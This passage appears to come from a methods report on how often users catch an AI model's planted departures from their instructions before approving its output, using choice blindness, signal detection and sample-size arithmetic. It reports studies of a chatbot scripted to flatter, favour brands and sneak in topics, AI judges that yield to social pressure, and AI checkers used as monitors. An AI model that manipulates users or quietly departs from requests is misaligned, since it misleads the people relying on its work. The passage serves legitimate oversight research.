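| A postponement | A postponement | The email has changed her memory of the request, or she has changed her mind |
| A postponement | A refusal | She is confused or guessing |

The first row includes both people who noticed the departure while reading and people who connected the output to their instructions only when they heard the questions. Asking participants when they first noticed the departure can help separate these groups, though their answers will again rely on memory.

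The request and the email should both be out of sight when the participant answers. If many people who received an email that followed their instructions also misstate what they asked for, the problem may be the question or the wording of the task. Repeated questions would make people read later outputs more carefully, so in a session with several outputs it is safer to ask only about the last one, or to interrupt a randomly chosen group.

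### Failure to notice or failure to report

Grassi and colleagues conclude that choice blindness comes largely from reluctance to report a false outcome, and partly from indifference and real changes of mind. In their account, people who seem blind often know what they chose but have ordinary reasons to let the false outcome pass. Complaining means interrupting the task, doubting the computer and perhaps accusing the experimenter.

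Their first experiment supports this well, but the second less so. Across both, they estimate that 65.5% of unreported swaps were covert detections. That figure combines 83% for photographs with 29% for faces, so it depends on how many people saw each kind. They limit the finding to in-person computerised tests. People tested with a card trick or a glued slip may have had other reasons for staying silent, and may more often have believed that the false choice was theirs.

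Wu cites the Tübingen experiments but considers covert detection immaterial for training data, since the false label is the same either way.

The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Suppose users review 100 planted deviations. They object to 10, notice another 50 without saying so, and miss 40. If the detection rate measures what users perceive, it is 60%. But a developer who sees only the sign-offs gets 90 approvals and can't tell the deviations users noticed from the ones they missed.

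A designer needs both answers. A company that knew only about the 90 approvals might have the assistant highlight its main decision, but in 50 of those cases the user had already seen it.

Wu's point also depends on what the system records. If it stored confidence ratings or comments along with approvals, these might reveal some silent detections.

Some of the reasons people stayed silent in the laboratory may not apply in real work. The most common explanation among people who never spoke up was that they thought the discrepancy was part of the experiment, but the treasurer would have no reason to think this about a wrong email. More people might therefore object outside a study than in one. Some participants thought they had pressed the wrong key, and the treasurer might similarly assume that she phrased her request badly. She might also notice the postponement and decide that it isn't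 worth asking the assistant to fix it.

A study of sign-off should therefore use concurrent detection as its main measure and count a deviation as caught only if the user objects to it before approving the output. The answers to the two questions can be a second measure, reported separately. The experimenter has to set both criteria before seeing any data, because someone who has seen the data could choose criteria that give the result they want.

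### Coding what people write

Even a spontaneous objection needs a rule. Suppose people reviewing the email to Mr Patel respond as follows:

| Response | Code |
|---|---|
| "I asked you to turn the contract down" | Detected |
| Changes the second sentence back to a refusal | Detected |
| "Could this be firmer?" | Possible |
| "The ending is a bit abrupt" | Not detected |
| "Good, it turns him down politely" | Not detected |

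The middle case is hard because the user may have noticed the postponement and asked politely for a refusal, or may only dislike the tone. Grassi and colleagues put vague remarks in a "possible detection" category, which covered 5 of the 328 photograph swaps and 6 of the 184 face swaps. A category this small has little effect on the detection rate. If it contains a third of the responses, the experimenter should report the rate with and without them.

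Grassi and colleagues counted participants as noticing a mismatch if they gave any sign of it or if their explanations referred clearly and explicitly to their original choice. Wu's stricter rule gave a detection rate of 9%, but adding the 69 explanations that fitted the original response would have raised it to 43.5%. Grassi's rule would probably not have accepted all 69, since many may have described the original response without referring to it as the participant's choice, but the gap shows how much the wording of a rule can affect the measured rate.

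In AI work, an explanation that fits the original request can mean the opposite of what it would mean after a swapped choice. Someone who is handed a different photograph but praises the one she chose still remembers it. If the treasurer praises the email for turning Mr Patel down when it doesn't, she has probably read her own request into it, which is some of the best evidence that she missed the change.

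Raters should not know which version a user received. With the email, they still need to know what the planted deviation was to recognise an objection to it. The experimenter can give them the request and both versions of the second sentence, then mix the comments on the faithful email with those on the altered one. Some comments will reveal the version anyway, but the vague comments, where a rater's expectations matter most, usually won't.

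At least two people should code every response independently. In Tübingen, two of the researchers did this and agreed on 97% of the explanations for photographs and 91% for faces, then settled their differences together. Percentages like these can flatter raters when objections are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

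κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Since participants reported about half of the photograph swaps, chance agreement was close to 50%, and 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.94. If only 9% of comments were objections, two raters who each labelled 9% of comments as objections at random would agree about 84% of the time, because both would usually choose "not detected". Agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only about 0.7.

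High agreement shows that raters apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be poor. Grassi and colleagues published transcripts with their codes for many of the swaps, so readers can judge the rule. An AI study should do the same, after removing anything that identifies the user.

### Adding an objection button

Many computerised experiments avoid coding by letting participants change the answer they are shown, as the survey in Argentina did with its question about changing answers. People asked to change about 45% of the answers the researchers had moved, but also about 7% of those left alone. Some of the 45% may therefore have been second thoughts or carelessness, and researchers can't tell which from the click alone.

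Grassi and colleagues chose spontaneous speech for this reason. It let them identify participants who noticed that the picture had changed and either decided they liked it or just carried on. With only a correction button, both groups would have appeared to miss the swap.

A button changes how users behave as well as what gets recorded. It makes objecting easier, which should reveal some detections that would otherwise stay covert. Users also learn from a button marked "This isn't what I asked for" that the assistant can depart from their instructions, and they may start checking for it. The detection rate then describes users of an assistant that has such a button. This is worth measuring if the developer plans to include one, but it is weaker evidence about assistants that offer only "send".

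For an ordinary email assistant, the experimenter can keep Yang's three options (send, request changes or hold), make each a single click, and add a comment box. Grassi and colleagues recommend making it as easy to report a mismatch as to keep quiet about it. When users request changes, the comment shows whether they object to the postponement or to something else, such as the punctuation.

To find out how many people notice but don't object, the experimenter can ask a random half of the participants, "Did it do what you asked?" after they click "send" and the email disappears. Because they can't reread the email, a "no" can't come from checking it at that point, though the question may still make them rethink what they remember. Those who answer "no" should then explain what was wrong, and raters should code the explanation by the same rule as the comments. These answers count as retrospective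 detection because the user has already approved the email.

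## Comparison conditions and false alarms

Suppose users ask for emails refusing Mr Patel's offer, and they object to 30 of 100 emails that postpone the answer instead. The detection rate is 30%, but some people ask for changes to almost every draft. If the same users also complain that 28 of 100 faithful emails don't do what they asked, the postponement explains almost none of the 30 objections. If they complain about only 2 faithful emails, it explains most of them.

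When an email follows the user's instruction, her complaint about it is a false alarm only if she says that it departs from the instruction. Asking for a warmer greeting doesn't count, just as it wouldn't count as detection if the email did depart from the instruction.

In Yang's investment experiment, 25% of people blocked or corrected the suspension letter, but 11.7% of those with the right letter also sent nothing. Comparison with the faithful output therefore shrinks the detection rate to about 13 percentage points. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size could just about be due to chance, even though seven people did get the suspension letter corrected.

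Other measures need the same comparison. In Sagana and colleagues' study of warnings, participants' average confidence in an identification fell from 69% to 44% after they saw a face they hadn't picked. It also fell from 71% to 66% when they saw the face they had picked, so only about 20 of the 25 points are due to the swap.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say that something is wrong. It sorts responses into four kinds:

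| | User objects | User doesn't object |
|---|---|---|
| Departing output | Hit | Miss |
| Faithful output | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The term "correct rejection" sounds odd here because the user has accepted the email and rejected only the idea that something is wrong with it. The hit rate, *H*, is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of faithful outputs that users object to.

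The theory assumes that every email gives the reader some impression that it is wrong, and that the strength of this impression varies from one reading to the next. For faithful emails the impressions form a bell curve. For departing emails they form a second curve of the same width, centred higher up. The reader objects whenever the impression is stronger than some threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

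*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so *z*(0.5) is 0, while *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) about −1. The formula works because each rate gives the distance from the criterion to the centre of one curve. If *F* is the false-alarm rate and *H* is the hit rate, the criterion lies −*z*(*F*) above the centre for faithful emails and −*z*(*H*) above the centre for departing ones. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the gap between the centres, *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

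The criterion has its own formula, which measures how far it lies above the midpoint between the curves:

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means that the reader is reluctant to object, and a negative one that she objects readily. Three imaginary groups show why an experimenter needs both numbers:

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and fairly sensitive | 30% | 2% | 1.53 | 1.29 |
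| Objecting almost at random | 30% | 28% | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Quick to object | 78% | 22% | 1.54 | 0.00 |

The quick objectors catch more than twice as many departures as the quiet group, but they are no better at distinguishing emails that depart from the instructions from those that follow them. If the quiet group objected more readily, they would catch as many departures and raise as many false alarms as the quick objectors.

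In a study by Grassi and colleagues, participants learned that some photographs had been swapped, then marked 84.4% of the swapped pairs and 3.3% of the others on a sheet. So *d′* is *z*(0.844) − *z*(0.033), or 1.01 + 1.84, which is 2.85. The researchers reported 2.73 because they calculated *d′* for each person and then averaged.

The two methods disagree because *z* is not a straight line: it rises more between 84% and 94% than between 74% and 84%. With high hit rates and low false-alarm rates, this curvature alone would usually make the average of the individual values higher than 2.85. The lower figure therefore probably comes from the treatment of perfect scores. The 41 participants made only 30 false marks, so at least 11 people made none, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. A researcher has to replace those zeros with a nonzero rate before averaging, which lowers the scores.

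The formula also helps with the dispute over covert detection. These participants reported only 56.4% of the swaps during the session. If their sensitivity was already 2.85, that hit rate implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, or roughly one mistaken objection in the 328 unaltered choices they had to explain. They may have noticed the swaps as well during the session as when they marked them later, but needed to be much more certain before speaking up. Their sensitivity during the session could also have been lower.

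### When nobody raises a false alarm

Zero false alarms will be common in studies of AI work, since most people don't accuse a correct email of being wrong. A standard remedy adds half an objection to each count and one output to each total:

*H* = (hits + 0.5) / (departing outputs + 1)

*F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (faithful outputs + 1)

With the correction, someone who marked all eight swaps on the sheet of photographs and none of the 22 other pairs would score 3.61 instead of infinity. The experimenter should apply the correction to everyone, including people whose scores would be finite without it, so that all the scores are comparable.

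The corrected *d′* depends on how many outputs people reviewed. A group that catches 3 of 10 departures and raises no false alarms on 10 faithful emails has a *d′* of 1.22. A group that catches 15 of 50 departures and raises no false alarms on 50 faithful emails has a *d′* of 1.82, although both groups have a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of zero. The higher score reflects only stronger evidence that the second group's false alarms are rare, and that group's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. Studies should therefore publish the raw counts and compare *d′* only between conditions with the same numbers of outputs.

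If each person reviews a single email, the experimenter can calculate *d′* only from the group's rates, not for each person. The group's *d′* may not describe any individual. For example, if 70% of users never read the email and the other 30% read it closely and always catch the postponement, the group's *d′* will be moderate even though no user is moderately sensitive.

### What the other comparisons isolate

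Faithful outputs show how often people object without cause. To learn why people miss departures, the experimenter also needs groups that each differ in one respect from the users who receive the altered email without warning.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Faithful output | Objections that have nothing to do with the departure |
| User told that a departure is present | How many departures people can find at all |
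| User told that one may be present | The effect of a warning |
| Instruction shown beside the output | The effect of having to remember or look up the request |
| Same output from a human assistant | The effect of believing that an AI wrote it |
| Automated checker | Whether the texts alone reveal the departure |

Users who are told that a departure is present should have to point to it, because otherwise they could object to every email and always be right. If 90% of them find the postponement and only 30% of users catch it in ordinary use, most of the misses come from how people read when they have no reason to be suspicious. If even the informed users find it only 40% of the time, the departure is obscure or debatable, and a low detection rate is weak evidence of carelessness. In this group, pointing to the wrong sentence is the equivalent of a false alarm.

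The experiments by Wu and by Dissanayake and colleagues differ in more than whether people could consult the original, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory. A new study could keep the treasurer's request on the screen beside the email for a random half of users. If those users noticed more departures, it might be because they remembered the request better, didn't have to scroll, or took the display as a hint that they were expected to compare the two. It would help to add a third group with a "show my request" button and record who presses it. If hardly anyone presses it but those who do catch most departures, forgetting is not the problem to fix.

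To compare the AI with a human assistant, both groups of users should receive the same email after the same wait. A person can't write to Mr Patel in three seconds, so the wait should be a few minutes. The human label may be the more accurate one, because the experimenter probably wrote the email by hand. If users miss as many departures when they believe a person wrote the email, the weakness lies in how people approve work generally, and an employer's approval of a secretary's letters is no better evidence that the letters followed instructions. But users may object less to a person out of politeness, so asking "Did it do what you asked?" after they send the email would help separate politeness from failure to notice.

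### Warning people that errors occur

Sagana and colleagues compared four groups of witnesses, who justified their identifications two days after making them. The first group read a warning before justifying their identifications that "procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures". The second group read the same warning only afterwards, and the third read a longer explanation afterwards of how the wrong person might end up on trial. The fourth group received no warning. The rates below are approximate, calculated from the odds ratios in the paper.

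| Group | Swaps detected at once | Swaps detected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 19% | 65% |
| Warned before seeing the false identifications | 31% | 61% |
| Same warning afterwards | 14% | 68% |
| Longer explanation afterwards | 14% | 50% |

Across all groups, participants detected 18.9% of the swaps at once and 60.9% by the end. The early warning seems to have helped participants detect swaps sooner without increasing the total they detected, but the evidence for the earlier timing is fairly weak. The early-warned group did reliably better than each of the two groups warned later, but its lead over the group with no warning could be due to chance (odds ratio 1.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 4.48). Three of the four groups had read no warning when they first saw the false identifications, so it would make sense to combine them into one larger comparison group.

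The totals are even weaker evidence about warnings than they appear, because they include swaps that participants detected after every group had been warned. A final questionnaire told all participants that the researchers might have altered some identifications, a more specific warning than any of the others. Participants detected 36.6% of all swaps only at that point. The totals can therefore hardly show what happens to people who never get a warning.

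A rise in immediate detection from 19% to 31% would be useful if it is real. But the study measured detection and confidence, so its results don't show whether the early warning also made people doubt more of the correct identifications. Researchers studying AI work could tell a random group that the assistant sometimes departs from requests, then compare that group's hits and false alarms with those of an unwarned group. If *d′* stays the same and *c* falls, the warning has made people complain more without helping them tell good emails from bad ones.

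### Flags in the AI Watchdog experiment

The lack of data on false alarms is a more serious problem in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), in which 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 turns followed scripts for "dark patterns", ways of steering users that may go against their interests. In those turns, the chatbot flattered the user, favoured one brand, claimed human experiences, slipped in a topic the user hadn't raised, or suggested something harmful. GPT-4o wrote the wording during each conversation.

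Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought contained a dark pattern. Each of the five conditions had 30 people. Two groups read a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also drafted an example. Two other groups saw an animated dog that barked when a separate AI model identified a possible pattern. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

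| Condition | Manipulative turns flagged | Steered choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Of the 150 participants, 120 flagged none of the manipulative turns. The differences in flagging between groups could be due to chance. Only the group with the dismissible warning accepted reliably fewer steered choices than the group without an intervention.

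Poonsiriwong and colleagues report hit rates but don't say how often participants flagged the 18 neutral turns, so the false-alarm rates are unknown. The group without an intervention flagged about 11 of its 300 manipulative turns. If it also flagged about 20 of its 540 neutral turns, the two rates were equal and its sensitivity (*d′*) was zero. If it flagged only one neutral turn, *d′* was about 1.1. The briefing may have helped people recognise manipulation or made them flag more messages of every kind.

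The manipulations were possible to see, despite the low hit rates. Two of the researchers judged a sample of 150 turns without knowing which ones followed a script. Each found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 scripted turns and in 2 of the 99 neutral ones, which gives a *d′* of about 3.2. They were looking for these patterns with definitions at hand, so they resemble users who know what may be wrong. Participants outside the briefed groups had no such definitions, and some may have found a message odd without considering it a "dark pattern".

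The pattern closest to a departure from an instruction is "sneaking", the researchers' name for bringing up an unrequested topic as if it followed from the question. Participants flagged only 2% of these turns. But the two researchers agreed less with the script here. One put 5 of the 8 sampled turns in that category, and the other put 7.

The figures on accepted choices also lack a faithful comparison. Every group talked to the manipulative chatbot, so nobody knows how many people would have accepted the same suggestions from a neutral one. Half of the participants without an intervention chose a hotel with a worse rating and a higher price, against 13% of those with the dismissible warning. The warning may have protected people from manipulation, but it could also have made them turn down good suggestions. Comparing the groups' choices on the neutral turns in the conversations would show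 whether it did.

### Failures that draw no reaction

Records of ordinary use are less artificial than these experiments, but researchers can't control what the AI wrote. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them. In 79% of those conversations, the user gave no sign of a problem. In 12% the user reacted, and in the other 9% the user reacted to only some of the failures.

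The 79% and the 87% of swaps that people let pass in the face experiment measure different things, partly because AI models decided what counted as a failure for the 79%. In a test on 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the labels when both worked from the same summary of coded signals, such as "user corrects AI", and on 86% when they worked from the conversations themselves. Neither figure measures whether the user would have called the result a failure.

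Many users also had no opportunity to react on the record, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message. Among conversations with several messages, the share of failures without a reaction fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof's totals suggest that single-message chats account for most of the invisible failures, although the researchers say otherwise. Users reacted to at least part of the failure in 13,189 conversations. If half of the failures in longer chats were invisible, those chats contributed at most about 13,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures. The rest, at least 73%, must come from single-message chats.

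Users who don't complain may also have noticed a problem. The most common type of invisible failure is the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends with the user's goal unmet and no complaint. Some of these users probably saw that the answer was useless and went elsewhere. The treasurer might likewise close the window on a bad draft and write to Mr Patel herself. In a sign-off experiment she would count as having withheld approval, but here she counts as not having reacted.

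In another type of failure, the "silent mismatch", the AI answers a plausible but different request and nobody remarks on it. These cases resemble undetected departures, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because the definition excludes mismatches that users did remark on. Many other failures were factual errors that users may have lacked the knowledge to recognise. The analysis does support the narrower claim that a company which looks only for complaints will overlook most of the failures in its records.

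To see whether newer models would change the results, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer 2,000 of the single-message chats again. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is encouraging, though Opus 4.6 judged the answers, including its own. The remaining failures were almost certain to be invisible, because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and so couldn't react to them.

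Anyone planting deviations can use the coded signals from this test. Silent assumptions about what the user wanted appeared in 15.8% of the original answers and 10.0% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of answers that gave more than the user asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

### Automated checkers

An automated checker is an AI model that receives the instruction and the output and reports any departure. If it reliably finds the postponement, the two texts contain enough information to reveal it, and users who miss it must be failing to read, remember or compare. A checker can also raise false alarms, so it must be tested on the same faithful outputs as the human participants.

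The barking dog in the AI Watchdog experiment relied on a checker of this sort, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In a trial on 90 turns, it agreed with the script 92% of the time, the best result among nine models, but agreement fell to about 80% during the experiment. The average participant's conversation produced 8.7 alerts on the 10 manipulative turns and 4.4 on the 18 neutral ones, for a hit rate of 87%, a false-alarm rate of 25% and a *d′* of about 1.8. A third of the alerts were false by the standard of the script, and people who see that many false alarms are likely to start dismissing the alerts.

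In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested a different ability by giving AI judges a version of the choice-blindness experiment. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of responses, picked the better one in each pair and explained why. The next message congratulated the model on choosing the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. In a control condition, the same message named the response the model had picked. This condition is the equivalent of a faithful output and shows the effect of the question alone.

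Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice in 1.5% of trials or fewer. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. Models accepted it more often when their first preference was weak, as people did with moral and political opinions.

Wu then removed the models' explanations from the conversation and left only the label of the chosen response. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false choice, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six still almost never accepted it, and one became less likely to. A reader of the abstract could easily mistake the extreme case, a surge from near zero to over 50%, for the general result.

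Wu concludes that the models detect the false choice by matching text instead of monitoring themselves. This may be a weakness in judges that are supposed to hold stable preferences, but a checker mostly compares one text with another and doesn't need self-knowledge. The result suggests that a checker should see the full instruction and never rely on a label such as "approved earlier". It doesn't show that the same models would detect that "decided to give our answer later" in a polite email contradicts a request to decline, which is much harder than finding a choice written a few lines earlier.

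Social pressure had a far larger effect. In another condition, the message correctly named the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then switched in 91.4% of trials. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the first two. Choosing between two mediocre responses is partly a matter of taste, so a checker with a written instruction might resist the pressure better. It would still be unwise to show it the assistant's assurance that the email turns Mr Patel down, or the treasurer's remark that the draft looks fine, before it has compared the email with her request.

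Several of the fifteen models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, have much stronger successors, so the rates may no longer apply. Anyone who wants to use a model as a checker can test a current one on the matched emails from the user study, giving it the request and one version of the email at a time, each in a fresh conversation. Its hits and false alarms can then be compared directly with those of the people who had to approve the same emails.

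## How often to plant deviations and how many participants to recruit

An experimenter who plants one deviation for each of 50 participants gets 50 chances to see whether people notice. Planting four for each would give 200 chances without recruiting anyone else. But once a participant has noticed one, she knows that the assistant's emails can be wrong, and she will probably read the rest as if someone had warned her. Grassi and colleagues point out that most earlier choice-blindness studies kept the number of swaps per person low for this reason and recruited more people instead. Their own study used eight swaps per person because its pupil measurements needed many trials.

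### The first plant and the later ones

In the memory study by Sagana and colleagues, 31 of the 88 participants objected to the first altered rating, 35 to the second and 41 to the third. The rise was steeper in the Tübingen photograph study, where Grassi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a report were 1.9 times as high at each swap as at the one before. A participant with a 20% chance of reporting one swap would then have a 32% chance of reporting the next and a 47% chance of reporting the one after.

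These participants may not have become much better at noticing. When they marked the swapped pairs on a sheet afterwards, the odds of a correct mark rose by a factor of only 1.18 with each swap, so much of the increase probably came from a greater willingness to speak up. Two of them said at the second swap that it had now happened twice. The treasurer might likewise let one postponement pass and complain about the next, but by then Mr Patel would already have the first email.

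The experimenter should therefore make the detection rate for the first planted deviation the main result and report the later ones separately. The later results are still useful because real users also become more careful after catching a mistake, but they can't show how a user reads when she has no reason to be suspicious.

For every participant in the Tübingen study, the first swap came at the seventh pair and the last at the twenty-ninth. By the later swaps, participants had practiced the task more and had also been tricked more often. An experimenter can separate these two effects by planting the first deviation in the fifth email for some participants and in the fifteenth for others. If both groups catch it equally often, practice alone doesn't explain a rise in detection over successive planted deviations.

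### Rare departures

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In another experiment, which mixed common and rare targets, people missed 11% of targets that appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% of those in 10% and 52% of those in 1%.

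Trained people show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that screeners detected more targets when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

The closest parallel to planting departures in real work is a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), which slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each radiologist saw about eight of them, and none reported recognising one as a plant. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed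 in ordinary work.

The laboratory session differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues thought poor motivation was unlikely to explain the gap, since the radiologists believed the cases in the clinic belonged to real patients.

If users of AI systems behave similarly, an experiment that plants departures in 20% of outputs will overstate how often users notice them when only 1% of real outputs contain one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu swapped four of each participant's 20 choices, or 20%. But several findings suggest that the effect may not carry over to emails.

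*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (a higher *c*), but their sensitivity (*d′*) did not reliably change. The shift in *c* was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the average may be too high. Few of the studies tested targets that appeared in more than 10% of searches, so there is little evidence about a rate like Wu's.

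Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared targets that appeared in 20% of searches with targets that appeared in 80%. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets when they were rare. Among another 98 people who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses. A user who approves an email seldom finds out whether it followed her instruction, so her situation is closer to that of the group without feedback.

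An experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses of rare targets mainly to lapses of attention. Such lapses seem at least as likely during the treasurer's fortieth routine email as during a search through a screen of shapes.

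The rate of planting probably matters most for people who notice some of the planted deviations. The 39 participants who objected to none of Wu's swaps may not have known that a fifth of their choices had changed. But a high rate can still affect people who notice and stay silent, so the experimenter can't assume it is harmless.

### Plants as a form of training

Planting deviations can also change how well people detect the ones nobody planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Some students also got 50 extra displays that always contained a T, spread through the session and followed by feedback. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did in a session without the extra displays, and they raised no more false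 alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit was mostly limited to the letter that appeared often in the extra displays.

Airport software similarly projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, both to train screeners and to monitor them. If an organisation regularly planted postponed decisions in emails, its staff might get better at catching postponements but not wrong sums. The detection rate would then describe staff who are used to planted departures, and the estimate of how many unplanted departures they miss would be unreliable for kinds that had not been planted.

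Matching the real rate takes a lot of participants' time when that rate is very low. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had 12 people search 2,000 pictures each so that every person would see 20 targets at a rate of 1%. Reviewing 2,000 emails at a minute each would take 33 hours. Planting one departure among 20 emails is a practical compromise. To see how much a higher rate matters, the experimenter can give everyone the same altered email in twentieth place, after three earlier plants for a random half of participants and none for the others. The difference between the two groups' detection rates on that email would combine the effects of rarity and of having already caught a mistake. Someone correcting a detection rate from a study with four plants would need that combined effect.

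### Why 200 trials are not 200 independent observations

In Wu's experiment, all 18 objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. The usual standard error for a proportion, √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], is 2.0 percentage points for a rate of 9% in 200 trials. That formula assumes that the results are independent. But if someone who has objected once is more likely to object again, her second objection adds less information than an objection from a new person.

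The following split is invented, but it fits all of Wu's totals:

| Swaps caught out of four | People | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |

To allow for the clustering, an analyst can give each person a single score, the share of their four swaps that they caught, and treat the 50 scores as the data. The scores average 9%, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points. Dividing that by √50 gives a standard error of 2.7 points instead of 2.0. The 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 14.4%, compared with Wu's 5.8% to 13.8%. Other splits with the same totals would give standard errors between 2.6 and 3.1 points, so the correction doesn't depend much on the invented details.

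With a standard error of 2.7 points, the 200 swaps carry as much information as about 109 independent ones. A general formula gives the loss. If each person gets *m* plants and the correlation between two results from the same person is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

In the invented split, *ρ* is about 0.28. Clustering was stronger with the photographs in Tübingen, where ten people reported none of their swaps and eight reported all of them. The spread of participants' totals implies a *ρ* of about 0.58, so the 328 swaps gave about as much information as 65 independent ones. The next table shows, for each level of clustering, how many single-plant participants one person replaces.

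| Plants per person | Worth when *ρ* = 0.28 | Worth when *ρ* = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Going from four planted deviations to eight adds little information in either case and gives participants four more chances to become suspicious. Two to four are probably enough to study detection of later deviations as well as the first.

### Models for repeated plants

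A *beta-binomial model* assumes that each person has her own probability of catching a plant, and estimates the average of these probabilities and how much they vary. Fitting it requires only how many plants each person received and how many she caught. Fitted to the average and spread of the invented split, it predicts that about 39 of 50 people will catch none of their four swaps, whereas independent trials would give 34. Under this model, most people have a very low chance of objecting and a few have a high one.

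A *mixed-effects logistic regression* can also account for which email a person read, where it came in the session and how many plants preceded it. It starts from a common level of detection and adjusts it for these factors and for each person. Grassi and colleagues used this kind of model to estimate the rise from one swap to the next.

The common level describes a typical user, whose detection rate can differ from the average over all users. If most users almost never notice a departure and a few nearly always do, the typical user's rate is close to zero even when users as a group catch 9% of departures. An organisation that wants to know how many departures go unnoticed needs the average, which the analyst can calculate from the model but shouldn't take directly from its intercept.

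### Sample sizes for one plant per person

With one plant per person, results from different people are independent and the arithmetic is simple. To estimate a detection rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, the experimenter needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

An expected rate of 20% and a margin of 5 points require 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 people. A margin of 3 points would require 683. If the experimenter doesn't know what rate to expect, 50% is the safe assumption because it requires the most people, 385 for a margin of 5 points. The 41 people in Tübingen were far too few to estimate first-swap detection precisely, because ten reports out of 41 give a 95% interval from about 14% to 39%.

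Comparing two review procedures takes more people. Suppose that 20% of users catch the postponement with the ordinary send button, and the experimenter hopes that showing the request beside the email will raise this to 30%. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

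which comes to 291 people. The number depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

| Detection with the new procedure | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 1,090 |
| 30% | 291 |
| 40% | 79 |

A study with 50 people per group can therefore detect only very large improvements, and a result of "no significant difference" would be little evidence about whether the new procedure helps. Researchers can measure the false-alarm rate from the faithful emails around the planted deviation without recruiting more participants, though false alarms from the same person will also cluster.

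### When nobody notices

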